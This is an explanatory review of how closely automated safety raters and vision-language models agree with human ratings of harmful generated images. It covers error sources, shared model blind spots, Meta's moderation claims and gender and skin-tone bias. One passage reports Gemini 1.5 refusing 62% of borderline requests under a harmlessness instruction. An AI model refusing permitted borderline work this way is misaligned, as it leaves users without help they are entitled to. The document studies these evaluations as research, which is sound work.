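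Appeals are more useful as individual cases than as a measure of agreement. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the image for adults, and Meta did so. The rule was fairly clear, and the platform had misapplied it. To measure agreement, a platform would need two moderators to label the same random sample of images without seeing each other's answers.

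### Four reasons for a split

Four policy raters could label the cooking-school poster, with its bleeding hand and safety caption, "unsafe" for four different reasons. One meant to click "safe" and missed. Another wasn't sure whether a safety poster counts as teaching material. A third saw a small copy with an unreadable caption. The fourth understood the poster and the policy but thought nobody should have to look at a wound in a kitchen. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell these reasons apart.

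**Carelessness** is the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. Rastogi and colleagues gave each rater five harmless pairs, such as a photo of an Irish dog with a matching prompt. Someone who always clicks "not at all harmful" would pass that check, so the researchers also looked for raters who chose this answer unusually often. They calculated the reliability of 0.24 after excluding low-quality raters, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of disagreement. Experts also make mistakes. In the 2021 police study, four analysts put one image in the most severe category and the fifth put it in the least severe, which the researchers regard as a likely coding error.

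Taking the majority of several ratings corrects most accidental mistakes. If each rater independently makes such a mistake on 5% of images, two raters will agree on 90.5% of them, but the majority of five raters will be wrong on only about 0.1%.

**Unclear rules** produce disagreements that a majority vote settles only by chance. The lowest UK severity category covers "erotic posing", and one analyst told Kloess and colleagues that this could be subjective. Analysts also disagreed about where the most severe category begins. Training can help a lot if someone first decides what the rule means. Adjudication, in which a senior person reviews disputed images, helps identify the rules that need work. However, a clearer rule may cover different images from the original, as CLUE's rewritten rules did.

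**Missing context** is harder to fix, because training can't supply facts that aren't in the picture. Police employees in the 2017 study found it difficult to judge some photographs without knowing who had taken them. Both police studies cite an earlier test in which doctors did no better than lay people at judging from photographs whether physically mature young women were adults. An adjudicator can help only if given more information than the picture, such as the user's prompt.

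Unlike real people in photographs, people in generated images have no actual age for raters to estimate. The policy therefore has to say whether raters should go by apparent age, the prompt or both.

Context also includes cultural knowledge. One Adversarial Nibbler prompt asked for a Jewish person eating a cheeseburger. A rater who doesn't see the prompt, or doesn't know that Jewish dietary law forbids combining meat and dairy, will see only a person eating a cheeseburger.

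**Differences of value** remain when careful people understand the rule and have the facts. The disputes over bias in DIVE probably include many of these, although Rastogi and colleagues didn't design their experiment to separate the four causes. Training raises agreement by asking raters to apply the policy instead of their own views. A rater who finds a picture offensive but permitted will pass it, and so will a colleague who finds it funny. Adjudication produces a single label, but the person who was overruled may still disagree. This can be acceptable for a release test, because the developer needs labels that follow the policy, but the developer would mislead readers by presenting those labels as what people in general consider harmful.

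A developer could estimate how much each cause contributes to disagreement by having disputed images rated several times. The same raters would first label the images again some weeks later, to show how often they had made mistakes or changed their minds. One of the 2017 raters said of her own labels that "on different days, I might have felt a bit differently". The developer would then clarify the rule and have the raters label the images again, and finally repeat this with the prompt and any other context included. Any remaining disagreement would mostly reflect different values.

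### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

The rate at which people agree with each other can be a badly misleading estimate of the best a model could achieve. If two policy raters agree on 82% of images, a model that agrees with people on 82% is not necessarily as good as a person.

Suppose every image has a correct label and each rater independently gets 90% of them right. Two raters then agree on 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²). A model can score higher than that, since a perfect one would agree with any one rater 90% of the time and with a majority vote of five raters 99% of the time. A single person would match the majority vote of five others on about 89% of images. A model that matched that vote on 82% would be noticeably worse than a person, even though its score would equal the agreement between two people. A fairer test holds out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and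 the model with the majority of the rest.

Differences in people's values limit how often any label can match their judgments. If 60% of people consider an image harmful and 40% don't, no single label can match more than 60% of them. Two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time, so a model that always gives the majority answer will agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgment is no better than theirs.

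Labels with high human agreement can also be the wrong standard for a model. In DIVE, 366 pairs received no flag from any policy rater. If the policy raters missed a harm in some of these pairs, a model that copied their labels would miss it too and still score well.

The seriousness of the errors also matters. Two policy raters who disagree on 10% of images may differ mostly on borderline cases. A model could disagree with them just as often because it doesn't recognize a particular extremist symbol, and those errors would be much worse for a release decision.

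Finally, the supposed ceiling depends on the images. The policy raters' own kappa was 0.79 on the full set of Adversarial Nibbler pairs but 0.29 on the DIVE pairs. A model with a kappa of 0.5 against individual policy raters would therefore look far worse than a person on the first set and better than a person on the second.

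## How closely do model ratings match human ratings?

Some automated raters agree with people on almost nine out of ten generated images, and others do little better than chance. Differences between the raters explain only part of this spread, because the studies also chose images in different ways, asked people different questions and reported different statistics.

Qu and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2024, on about 10,000 images. Leng and colleagues tested three automatic checkers on 400 images to choose one for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) asked people to check the automatic labels in their training data. Rastogi and colleagues tested several models on DIVE, their set of 1,000 generated images that people often disagree about. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, on generated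 video clips with sound.

| Study | Images | Policy or question | Human raters | Automated rater | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 10,146 real and generated images | Eleven categories from OpenAI's policy | Two authors, plus a third where they disagreed | GPT-4V | F1 | 0.71 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,037 of the same images | As above | As above | Six raters from 2025 and 2026 | F1 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
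| Leng and colleagues | 400 generated images | Safe or unsafe | Two experienced annotators, who settled disagreements by discussion | Three automatic checkers | Percentage agreement | 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% |
| Poppi and colleagues | 1,000 generated images | Harmful or inappropriate content | Three annotators per image, from a pool of 20 | NudeNet and Q16 combined | Percentage agreement | 81% |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 generated images (DIVE) | Safety guidelines | Five policy raters per image | LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 | Share flagged | 34% and 25%, against 24% for policy raters |
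| Rastogi and colleagues | As above | Personal judgment of harm, from 0 to 4 | About 32 members of the public per image | A small Gemma model | Kendall's tau | 0.02, or 0.23 when told the rater's demographics |
| Jiang and colleagues | 32,592 generated clips | Whether the clip shows the intended harm | Three experts per clip | Majority of three general models | Share flagged | 49%, against 76% for the experts |

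Results from different image sets can't be ranked against each other. An F1 of 0.71 and an agreement of 81% measure different things, and even two percentages are hard to compare when one set has more borderline images. The table omits CLUE's accuracy of up to 94.8% because its correct labels came from the prompts used to generate the images, not from human ratings.

### Real pictures and generated ones

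Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for 158 terms related to harm. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of images from generators such as Stable Diffusion. Even the harmless images therefore turned up in a search for harm, which probably makes them harder to rate than ordinary pictures. Fleiss' kappa among the annotators was only 0.47, although some of their disagreements were about whether an image was too unclear to classify.

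Qu and colleagues tested each older classifier only on the kinds of harm that it covered. These are some of their results:

| Rater | Type | Test images | F1 on real images | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Classifier trained on real images | Sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Classifier trained on real images | Sexual | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Q16 | Classifier trained on real images | Violent | 0.69 | 0.61 |
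| MultiHeaded | Classifier trained on generated images | Sexual | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | General VLM | All categories | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| InstructBLIP | General VLM | All categories | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA | General VLM | All categories | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The classifiers trained on real pictures did worse on generated ones, while the one trained on generated pictures did better on them. Training data doesn't explain every result, though, because Q16's F1 in the "shocking" category rose from 0.63 on real images to 0.84 on generated ones.

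Qu and colleagues looked through the classifiers' mistakes and noticed two features common in generated images, a painted style and a grid of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took real images that the classifiers had flagged correctly and made nine variations of each, six in an oil-painting style of increasing strength and three in grids of different sizes. The classifiers generally missed more images as the style got stronger or the grid finer. The test was small, with 17 originals and 153 variations, and the score could only fall because the classifiers had flagged every original correctly.

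Qu and colleagues based the reference labels on content regardless of style, though they call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in artistic form. A rater that is more lenient towards painted nudes therefore scores lower, but it might match people who follow a policy with an exception for art.

About 40% of the images are harmful, so a rater that flagged every image would have an F1 score of 0.57. GPT-4V scored higher than that, but LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored slightly lower, at 0.55 and 0.56 overall. GPT-4V scored 0.71 on both real and generated images, but it performed slightly worse on the generated ones. Harm was more common among them (44%, against 36% of real images), so a rater with the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets would have scored about 0.75 on the generated images.

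GPT-4V matched the human labels more closely when it received more of the policy. When Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe, F1 was 0.61. Adding the definitions of harm raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition raised it to 0.71. Some of the mismatch therefore came from GPT-4V applying different rules from the annotators rather than failing to recognize what was in the image.

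### Newer raters on the same images

GPT-4V is now several generations old. Jiang and colleagues, who developed the PerceptGuard model, tested newer raters on part of UnsafeBench and on two other sets of labeled images, VLGuard and one from LlavaGuard's developers.

| Rater | F1 on UnsafeBench | F1 on LlavaGuard's images | F1 on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
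| SingGuard-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| PerceptGuard | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

PerceptGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni lead on UnsafeBench, but both trained on other UnsafeBench images labeled by the same annotators, so they could have learned what those annotators consider harmful. PerceptGuard's training data included 4,075 of these images. SingGuard beats both models on the other two sets. PerceptGuard also trained on images from those sets, but fewer, and the 1,086 from LlavaGuard were all harmless.

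Qwen3-Omni is the only general model in the table, and its scores are very low. If the UnsafeBench test images have the same mix as the full set, an F1 of 0.23 means the model missed at least two thirds of the harmful ones. This score may understate what the model can recognize, because Jiang and colleagues treat each image as a user's request to an AI system. A model can recognize violence in a picture without classifying the request as harmful.

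A model can score well on ordinary test sets and still match human ratings poorly on harmless images that look harmful. Jiang and colleagues also used 428 pairs of an image and a text. In each pair, one part may look unsafe alone but the combination is harmless, much like the cooking-school poster with its bleeding hand. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 43% of the pairs, Shieldstral 56%, SingGuard 68% and Nemotron-Guard 78%. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so these aren't false alarm rates for everyday images.

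### Is 89% as good as a person?

Leng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with human ratings on 59.0% of images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. With 400 images, the margins of error are about five, four and three percentage points, so the order is clear for this kind of image. The Stable Diffusion checker may have scored low partly because it covers a short list of concepts, while the prompts behind the images also covered violence, hate and politics.

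The Moderation API disagreed with the human consensus on about 43 of the 400 images. If half of the images were unsafe, the two annotators also disagreed with each other on about 43 before their discussion. These equal counts don't show that the API was as accurate as a person, because its labels were compared with the final consensus, while the annotators' labels were compared with each other. If the discussion settled each disputed image in favor of one annotator, they made about 21 errors each on average. The average annotator would then have matched the consensus on about 95% of the images, with half as many errors as the API. This comparison somewhat favors the annotators, because they made the consensus themselves. A third person who took no part in the discussion would be a fairer benchmark.

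Leng and colleagues also repeated their main analysis with the Unsafe Diffusion classifier. With both this classifier and the Moderation API, newer multimodal generators produced unsafe images more often on average than diffusion models, but the individual figures were less stable. On one set of prompts, the multimodal generator Bagel had an average unsafe score of 0.47 with the Moderation API and 0.62 with Unsafe Diffusion. Janus, another multimodal generator, scored lower with Unsafe Diffusion than both main diffusion models on two of the five prompt sets.

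Poppi and colleagues were training a safer version of CLIP, a model that links images and text, and needed to know which of their generated images were harmful. They labeled an image unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. Neither is a VLM. The majority vote of human annotators matched 81% of the image labels and 86% of the labels that a language model had given to captions.

Because the sample contained equal numbers of images with each automatic label, chance agreement is exactly 50%, and 81% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Agreement could differ on the full dataset, which has a different mix of labels. The criterion given to the human raters, whether an image was "harmful or inappropriate", also leaves more to personal opinion than a written policy does.

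Poppi and colleagues then used the same two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, to measure how well the training had worked. On one set of prompts, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images they flagged as harmful fell from 38.1% to 3.5% with the new model. A generator steered by these classifiers' labels may learn to avoid what they flag and still produce harm that they miss. The study also used other classifiers and human judges, which makes a real improvement likely, but the 3.5% figure depends on two classifiers whose labels people disagreed with about one time in five.

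A much higher figure comes from the training data for PerceptGuard. A VLM labeled the parts of 9,329 records that combined text with an image, video or sound, and GPT-6 checked the labels. Jiang and colleagues report that human experts then audited 10% of the labels and agreed with 95.4% of those. If the auditors could see the existing labels, as auditors usually can, they may have accepted borderline ones that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. This audit's agreement rate therefore isn't comparable to agreement with people who labeled the images independently.

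### Tests on images that divide people

On DIVE, policy raters flagged 24% of the image and prompt pairs and ShieldGemma 2 flagged 25%, which looks like close agreement. But they often flagged different pairs. Rastogi and colleagues counted how often the policy raters' majority, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 all gave the same label:

| Type of harm | Pairs | All three flag | All three pass | Split |
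|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 16 | 307 | 127 (28%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 51 | 115 | 134 (45%) |
| Violent | 250 | 21 | 87 | 142 (57%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 88 | 509 | 403 (40%) |

All three flagged 88 of the same pairs. If they had flagged pairs independently at their usual rates, that number would have been about 20, so their agreement is better than chance but limited. Their Fleiss' kappa is about 0.33. Individual policy raters had a kappa of 0.29 with each other on these pairs (somewhat lowered by the way the pairs were chosen), so the two models don't seem especially far from people here.

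The human raters also saw the prompt as well as the image, so their task differed somewhat from the two models' task. ShieldGemma 2 had no built-in rule against stereotypes to apply to the 450 bias pairs.

Rastogi and colleagues then compared all three with the public's ratings. They took the public's most common score for each pair and counted the pair as harmful if that score reached a threshold. Like the policy raters, both models missed many of the bias pairs that the public considered harmful. They missed fewer of the sexual images, but only LlavaGuard did fairly well on the violent ones.

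The same team also tested whether a general VLM could stand in for particular members of the public. They gave a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters the prompt and the image and asked for a harm score from 0 to 4. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which, ties aside, is the share of image pairs that the model and a person put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Gemma's tau was 0.02, so it ordered about 51% of the pairs the way people did, close to the 50% expected by chance.

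When the researchers told Gemma to answer as a person of a given gender, age and ethnicity, tau rose to 0.23, which means about 62% of pairs were in the same order. Adding five example ratings made no further difference. The demographic details may not explain the increase, because the demographic prompt also stated that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. The prompt without demographics did not indicate which end of the scale was which. Testing a prompt that explains the scale without mentioning demographics would show which change mattered.

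Rastogi and colleagues point out that their model was much smaller than the best available, so 0.23 shouldn't be read as a limit for larger models. Jiang and colleagues used newer, more capable models to rate video clips, and the ratings still differed widely from people's.

### What agreement between models shows

Jiang and colleagues tested how often four generators could be made to produce harmful clips. They first had three general models, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, rate the results. All three models agreed on only 62% of the 32,592 clips. Qwen flagged 58% as harmful, Doubao 49% and Gemini 39%. Three experts, each with at least four years of experience in AI safety research, then rated every clip, and all three agreed on 96%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93 for the experts and about 0.50 for the models, the latter inferred from the models' flagging and agreement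 rates.

The experts also found much more harm:

| Generator | Clips | Harmful, by experts' majority | Harmful, by models' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 11,024 | 91.7% | 54.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 5,024 | 78.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 9,324 | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 7,220 | 51.9% | 40.1% |
| All | 32,592 | 75.6% | 49.0% |

Even if every clip that the models' majority flagged was truly harmful, the models missed at least 35% of the clips that the experts considered harmful. They also lost most of the difference between generators. The experts' rates for LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman are 13 percentage points apart, and the models' rates are almost identical. (The two generators didn't receive all the same requests, so neither gap is a clean measure of which one is safer.)

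The experts received a description of the harm that each request was meant to produce. Knowing what to look for probably made them agree more and may have made them flag more clips. But they counted a clip as safe if it showed only some other kind of harm, which should have lowered the number they flagged. When people inspected the models' mistakes, they found that the models had missed harm that emerged only from sound and picture together, and had overlooked harmful text and symbols in the frame. Only the second kind of mistake applies to still images.

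Jiang and colleagues discarded the models' labels and used the experts' for their results. The low agreement between the models was a good reason to do so, because when two raters answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum on the number of errors. High agreement wouldn't have been enough reason to keep the models' labels, since both raters can give the same wrong answer.

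Disagreement between models gives only a minimum for their error rate, and the actual rate can be much higher. The three models disagreed on 38% of the clips, and at least one model was wrong on each of those, so their average error rate must be at least 13%. Judged by the experts' labels, it was at least 27%, because the models' totals fell short of the experts' by that much on average.

Shared errors are the main problem. Suppose that each of three models misses 20 out of 100 harmful images. If the misses are independent, a majority vote misses about ten images, and all three models miss fewer than one on average. If all three miss the same 20 because none of them recognizes a certain extremist symbol, the vote still misses 20, and those images look like the safest in the test because every model rated them safe.

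Different models probably make some of the same mistakes, because developers often train one model on another's output and because models learn from similar material on the web. Google, for example, used Gemini to label ShieldGemma 2's training data. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images, some with neo-Nazi tattoos, that neither GPT-4V nor Q16 flagged, even though the two systems work quite differently.

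DIVE has a similar pattern. LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and the policy raters were unanimous on 72% of the bias pairs, compared with 55% of the sexual pairs and 43% of the violent ones. Yet bias is also the category where they most often passed images that the public found harmful. The high agreement doesn't show whether those were errors, because that depends on what the policy says about stereotypes.

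Disagreement between models is useful for deciding which images a person should check. A developer also needs people to rate a random sample of the images on which the models agree, because all of the models' shared errors are among those images.

### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. This is one of the few claims by a large platform that AI matches or beats human reviewers, and it covers posts in general, not generated images specifically. Dupré quotes it as Meta's reply to the employees who complained to the Guardian.

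Both of Meta's percentages are relative, and the statement doesn't include the rates behind them. Making 13% fewer mistakes than people means a rate of 17.4% if people make mistakes in 20% of decisions, but 0.87% if they make mistakes in 1%. If people and AI reviewed the same posts, people found at most 91% of the violations, because otherwise the AI couldn't have found 10% more. But people might have found only 50%, and the AI 55%.

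It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Mistakes "when enforcing against violating content" could mean only wrongful removals or could include violations that stayed up. Meta's statement doesn't include who decided which answers were correct, how many posts were tested, or whether the human reviewers had their usual time and context. If another model supplied the correct answers, the result might mostly show that two models agree.

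The employees' account also lacks error rates and a comparison with how often people made the same mistakes before. Employees who deal with complaints mostly see cases that went wrong, so they could describe the kinds of failure accurately but misjudge how common they are.

Some of their complaints are about what happens after a mistake. They said that some teams have lost a third to a half of their staff, that others no longer exist, and that users have a harder time getting a bad decision fixed. A system could make fewer mistakes per decision and still leave more people with an uncorrected mistake. The total number of mistakes can also rise if AI reviews many more posts than people did. With ten times as many decisions and a 13% lower error rate, there would be almost nine times as many mistakes.

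*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already handled half of Meta's content review in June, and that the company expected this share to grow by the end of the year.

The only evidence about generated content in Dupré's article comes from earlier reporting by the same outlet, Futurism, which found that Meta had left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. Those cases don't show whether a model, a person or the policy was at fault. To compare its AI with people properly, Meta would have to test both on the same posts and publish how many violating and non-violating posts each judged correctly and incorrectly, broken down by language and type of violation.

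## Which images do model raters misjudge systematically?

Some of a model rater's mistakes are random, but others reflect a bias, which here means that the error rate depends on a feature of the image, the people in it or the rating task. In a 2025 test, several VLMs passed most pictures of hate and harassment as safe, and older classifiers of sexual content flagged harmless photos of women more often than photos of men. Taking the majority of a rater's repeated judgments doesn't remove a bias. People can also deliberately produce or alter images to mislead raters, as *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* shows.

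### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can test for bias by changing only one feature of an image and comparing the error rates. For example, a rater might see 400 harmless safety posters like the cooking school's, each in two versions that differ only in the skin tone of the hand. If it flags both versions of 20 posters, only the lighter version of 8, and only the darker version of 24, its false alarm rate is 7% for lighter hands and 11% for darker ones. McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare generators, gives p = 0.007, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

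The developer would then repeat the test with posters that break the policy. A rater that rarely flags one group's images will raise few false alarms for that group but may also miss more of the harmful ones.

A model that flags images of men and women differently is biased only if the correct label doesn't depend on gender. Instagram allows male nipples but requires people to cover female ones, so under that policy the correct label does depend on gender. Removing that difference would require changing the policy.

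It is also hard to change only one feature of an image. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) found that shifting a picture's colors or hiding an object in it could distort measurements of a VLM's gender bias. An editing model that turns a man into a woman may also alter the lighting or the clothes. One safeguard is to add a control edit that shouldn't affect the ratings, such as recoloring the chopping board. If that edit shifts the ratings as much as changing the skin tone did, the test gives little evidence about skin tone.

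### Recognizing a concept and judging it unsafe

A rater can fail to recognize a swastika, or recognize it and still rate the image as safe. In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested separately whether models recognize unsafe concepts and whether they judge them to be unsafe. They used 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts from UnsafeBench. At least two of three experts had confirmed that each image clearly showed its concept.

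Qu and colleagues tested recognition by asking eight VLMs to choose which of four concepts an image showed. They tested judgment by asking the VLMs five general questions, such as whether the image was safe to view on social media. They then repeated these questions with a blank image and the concept named in words.

| Model | Recognized the concept | Judged the image unsafe | Judged the named concept unsafe |
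|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 97% | 70% | 92% |
| LLaVA-13B | 95% | 58% | 95% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 95% | 42% | 93% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 95% |
| CogVLM | 90% | 43% | 91% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 61% | 14% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL | 53% | 36% | 81% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45% | 52% | 85% |

All eight models did much better with words than with pictures. The gap between recognition and judgment is less certain, because the recognition test was fairly easy. The three wrong options came from other categories of harm, so a model could often find the right one by elimination. The scores also leave out the third of answers in which a model refused or chose no option. When LLaVA-7B judged a picture of a Confederate flag without such options, it described the flag as the national flag of the United States and called the picture safe. Some of the judgment errors are therefore probably recognition errors.

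GPT-4V flagged 85% of the violent images and 85% of the sexual ones, but only 56% of the hateful images and 47% of those involving deception. Several models often failed to flag images of conspiracy theories and harassment. LLaVA-7B described a picture of cyberbullying as a person using a laptop and ignored the words "You Loser" in the image. Qu and colleagues suggest that such images are rare in training data.

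These questions included no written policy, and a developer could reasonably permit a flat-earth picture that Qu and colleagues count as unsafe. The easiest fix is therefore to name the banned symbols and claims in the policy, since adding definitions of harm also improved GPT-4V's performance on UnsafeBench.

Qu and colleagues tried further training instead. They rewarded LLaVA-7B for correct verdicts, with a bonus for longer explanations. After training, the model flagged 88% of the unsafe test images, up from 51%, while its accuracy on safe ones fell from 96% to 92%. But the safe images were ordinary photos of everyday things, so the test didn't show whether the model can recognize a harmless image that looks harmful as safe. On a separate collection of morally positive and negative pictures, accuracy rose only from 67% to 72%, so much of the improvement may be specific to the 75 concepts.

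### When the context decides

A Confederate flag may be acceptable in a documentary and unacceptable in a post that promotes an extremist group. Qu and colleagues wrote one acceptable and one harmful use for each concept and put them in the question to three of the VLMs. The share of images judged unsafe, which for acceptable uses follows from the published accuracy, was:

| Model | General question | Harmful use | Acceptable use |
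|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 52% | 88% | 67% |
| LLaVA-7B | 37% | 95% | 74% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 42% | 91% | 60% |

Mentioning an acceptable use in the question should have lowered the share, but the share rose for all three models. The wording is a likely reason, since these models react more strongly to words than to pictures. The question about the documentary, for example, mentioned "extremist movements and their symbols". A rater that sees the user's prompt, or a policy full of alarming terms, could be swayed the same way.

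Larger models may handle context better. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o's decisions about hate speech matched people's, particularly on slurs that a marginalized group has reclaimed. That experiment didn't concern generated images.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of context here, pairs each of 8,187 real photos with a message that a user might send to an AI assistant. People graded the photo, the message and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content deals with a harmful subject without promoting harm, as in teaching or news.

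In a detailed comparison, five VLMs were about 90% accurate when the photo, the message and their combination were all unsafe, but 20% to 55% accurate when a safe photo and a safe message were unsafe together. One such item pairs a photo of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like, and together they suggest suicide. The lower range is rough because Palaskar and colleagues list only 126 pairs of human ratings for that combination. If three people rated each item, that is about 42 items, which gives each model's score a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

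In 34% of the errors, the model had graded the photo and the message correctly on their own, so failing to understand one of them doesn't explain every error. The models also erred in the other direction. They tended to call a combination unsafe if either part was, even when the whole was educational. A rater that does this would flag the cooking-school poster for its wound regardless of the caption.

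Borderline severity was hard to judge even without a message. Given only the photos and three possible grades, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched a single researcher's grades about 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect that researcher's own sense of where borderline begins.

Palaskar and colleagues also found that the models' verdicts on a photo and text together followed their verdicts on the text alone more closely than their verdicts on the photo alone. They conclude that the models underuse the photo, but the makeup of the test explains part of the pattern. Any item with unsafe text counts as unsafe, and such items make up 2,401 of the 2,689 unsafe ones (89%), so a perfect rater's verdicts would also follow the text closely.

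One proposed remedy was a prompt that made the model assess the photo, then the message, then both together. It raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.54 for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to 0.51 for a small Qwen model, but hardly changed the results of three stronger models.

Changing the general instructions did even less to improve judgment. Gemini 1.5, acting as an assistant, refused 91% of unsafe requests and 62% of borderline ones when the instruction stressed harmlessness, but only 54% and 10% when it stressed helpfulness. These figures measure refusals to answer, not image ratings, but a developer who rewords a rater's instructions should check whether fewer false alarms come with many more misses.

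Stereotypes are a harder case, because people disagree about which ones are harmful. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 missed many of the bias images that the public found harmful in DIVE. ShieldGemma 2 has no rule about stereotypes, and lowering the threshold of 0.5 that Rastogi and colleagues used would not have given it one. A developer who wants to bar some stereotypes has to describe them in the policy and test the rater on pairs of images, such as a male boss with a female secretary and a female boss with a male secretary.

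### Women, men and skin tone

The best-known tests of gender bias predate the wide use of VLMs as raters. For The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photos through classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's classifier gave a photo of two women in underwear a 96% score for "raciness" and a photo of two men in underwear 14%. It also classified a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination as sexually explicit, with 82% confidence.

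One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then changed a single feature of his own picture. The picture scored below 22% when he was bare-chested in long pants, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was only next to him. The bra evidently affected the score more than the person did. The gap between the two underwear photos may therefore come from the clothes as much as from gender, although a classifier that treats bras as racy will still mostly penalize women.

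The journalists chose their photos by hand and published no error rates. Microsoft replied that its initial results didn't suggest more false alarms for women.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured the false alarm rates of three classifiers, none of them a VLM. They used thousands of web photos from Google's Conceptual Captions collection and treated all of them as harmless.

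| Classifier | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN, an image classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| CLIP-classifier, trained on web images | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The gaps were smaller on a second collection of images, which showed everyday scenes. CLIP-classifier flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men, and Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 1.2% of both. Some of the 18.5% could reflect the content of the photos, since web photos of women may include more swimwear or posing than those of men. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because many of the flagged women were playing sports or eating, and maps of the pixels that most affected the result often centered on their faces.

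Children's photos caused false alarms too. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of them, a higher rate than for any other age group. Many of the flagged photos showed babies in diapers or without clothes.

Leu and colleagues found fewer false alarms for images of people with darker skin, but they didn't measure how often raters missed harm. OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images, a different system, missed more of the images tagged as showing Black children. Both results could occur if raters give lower harm scores to images of darker-skinned people in general, which would reduce false alarms but increase missed harm. Neither study reports both kinds of error by group, so they can't show whether this is the cause.

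VLMs don't all share the older pattern. Zawadzka and Głomb (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested VLMs on photos from the same Google collection. Two were stricter with images of men, and two removed more images of women. Models that reasoned before answering weren't consistently less biased. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of a model's bias from tests of another model, or rely on reasoning to fix it.

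A biased rater also distorts comparisons of generated images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares how often a standard detector of sexual content flags generated images of women and men. If the detector flags more women, the generator may be drawing them with fewer clothes, or the detector may score women higher in the same clothes. People have to label a sample from each group to separate these explanations.

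The main remedy is to measure the rater's sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, and to retrain or replace the rater if either differs between groups. Reliably distinguishing a 5% false alarm rate from an 8% one requires about 1,050 harmless images per group, though edited pairs can reduce this number. Using a VLM to label the people in those images would be risky. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Phi and Qwen models correctly classified only 0% and 5% of people with the second-darkest of six skin types, while Gemini correctly classified 96%, even though an answer one type off counted as correct.

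### Body type, art and local standards

The evidence on body type is much weaker. BuzzFeed News' *Influencers Say Instagram Is Biased Against Plus-Size Bodies* reports complaints but no error rates. It also relays a possible explanation, that a larger person in a bikini shows more skin-colored pixels. Haimson and co-authors analyzed 83 public comments on Instagram's removal of two posts that showed trans users' bare chests. Commenters said the nudity policy itself enforced a narrow view of gender. Both sources concern Instagram's decisions, which the policy, the classifier and human moderators may all affect.

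The kind of test used for women and men could also include both groups. A generator can draw a person in the same swimwear with several body types, and policy raters can check that the edits haven't changed the correct label.

Artistic style can cause both missed harmful images and false alarms. In the UnsafeBench test, older classifiers missed more harmful images as an oil-painting effect became stronger. Riccio, Curto and colleagues tested three classifiers on artistic nudes in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) and found that performance varied with gender and style. They propose a classifier that uses text as well as the image, because the image alone often isn't enough to tell art from pornography.

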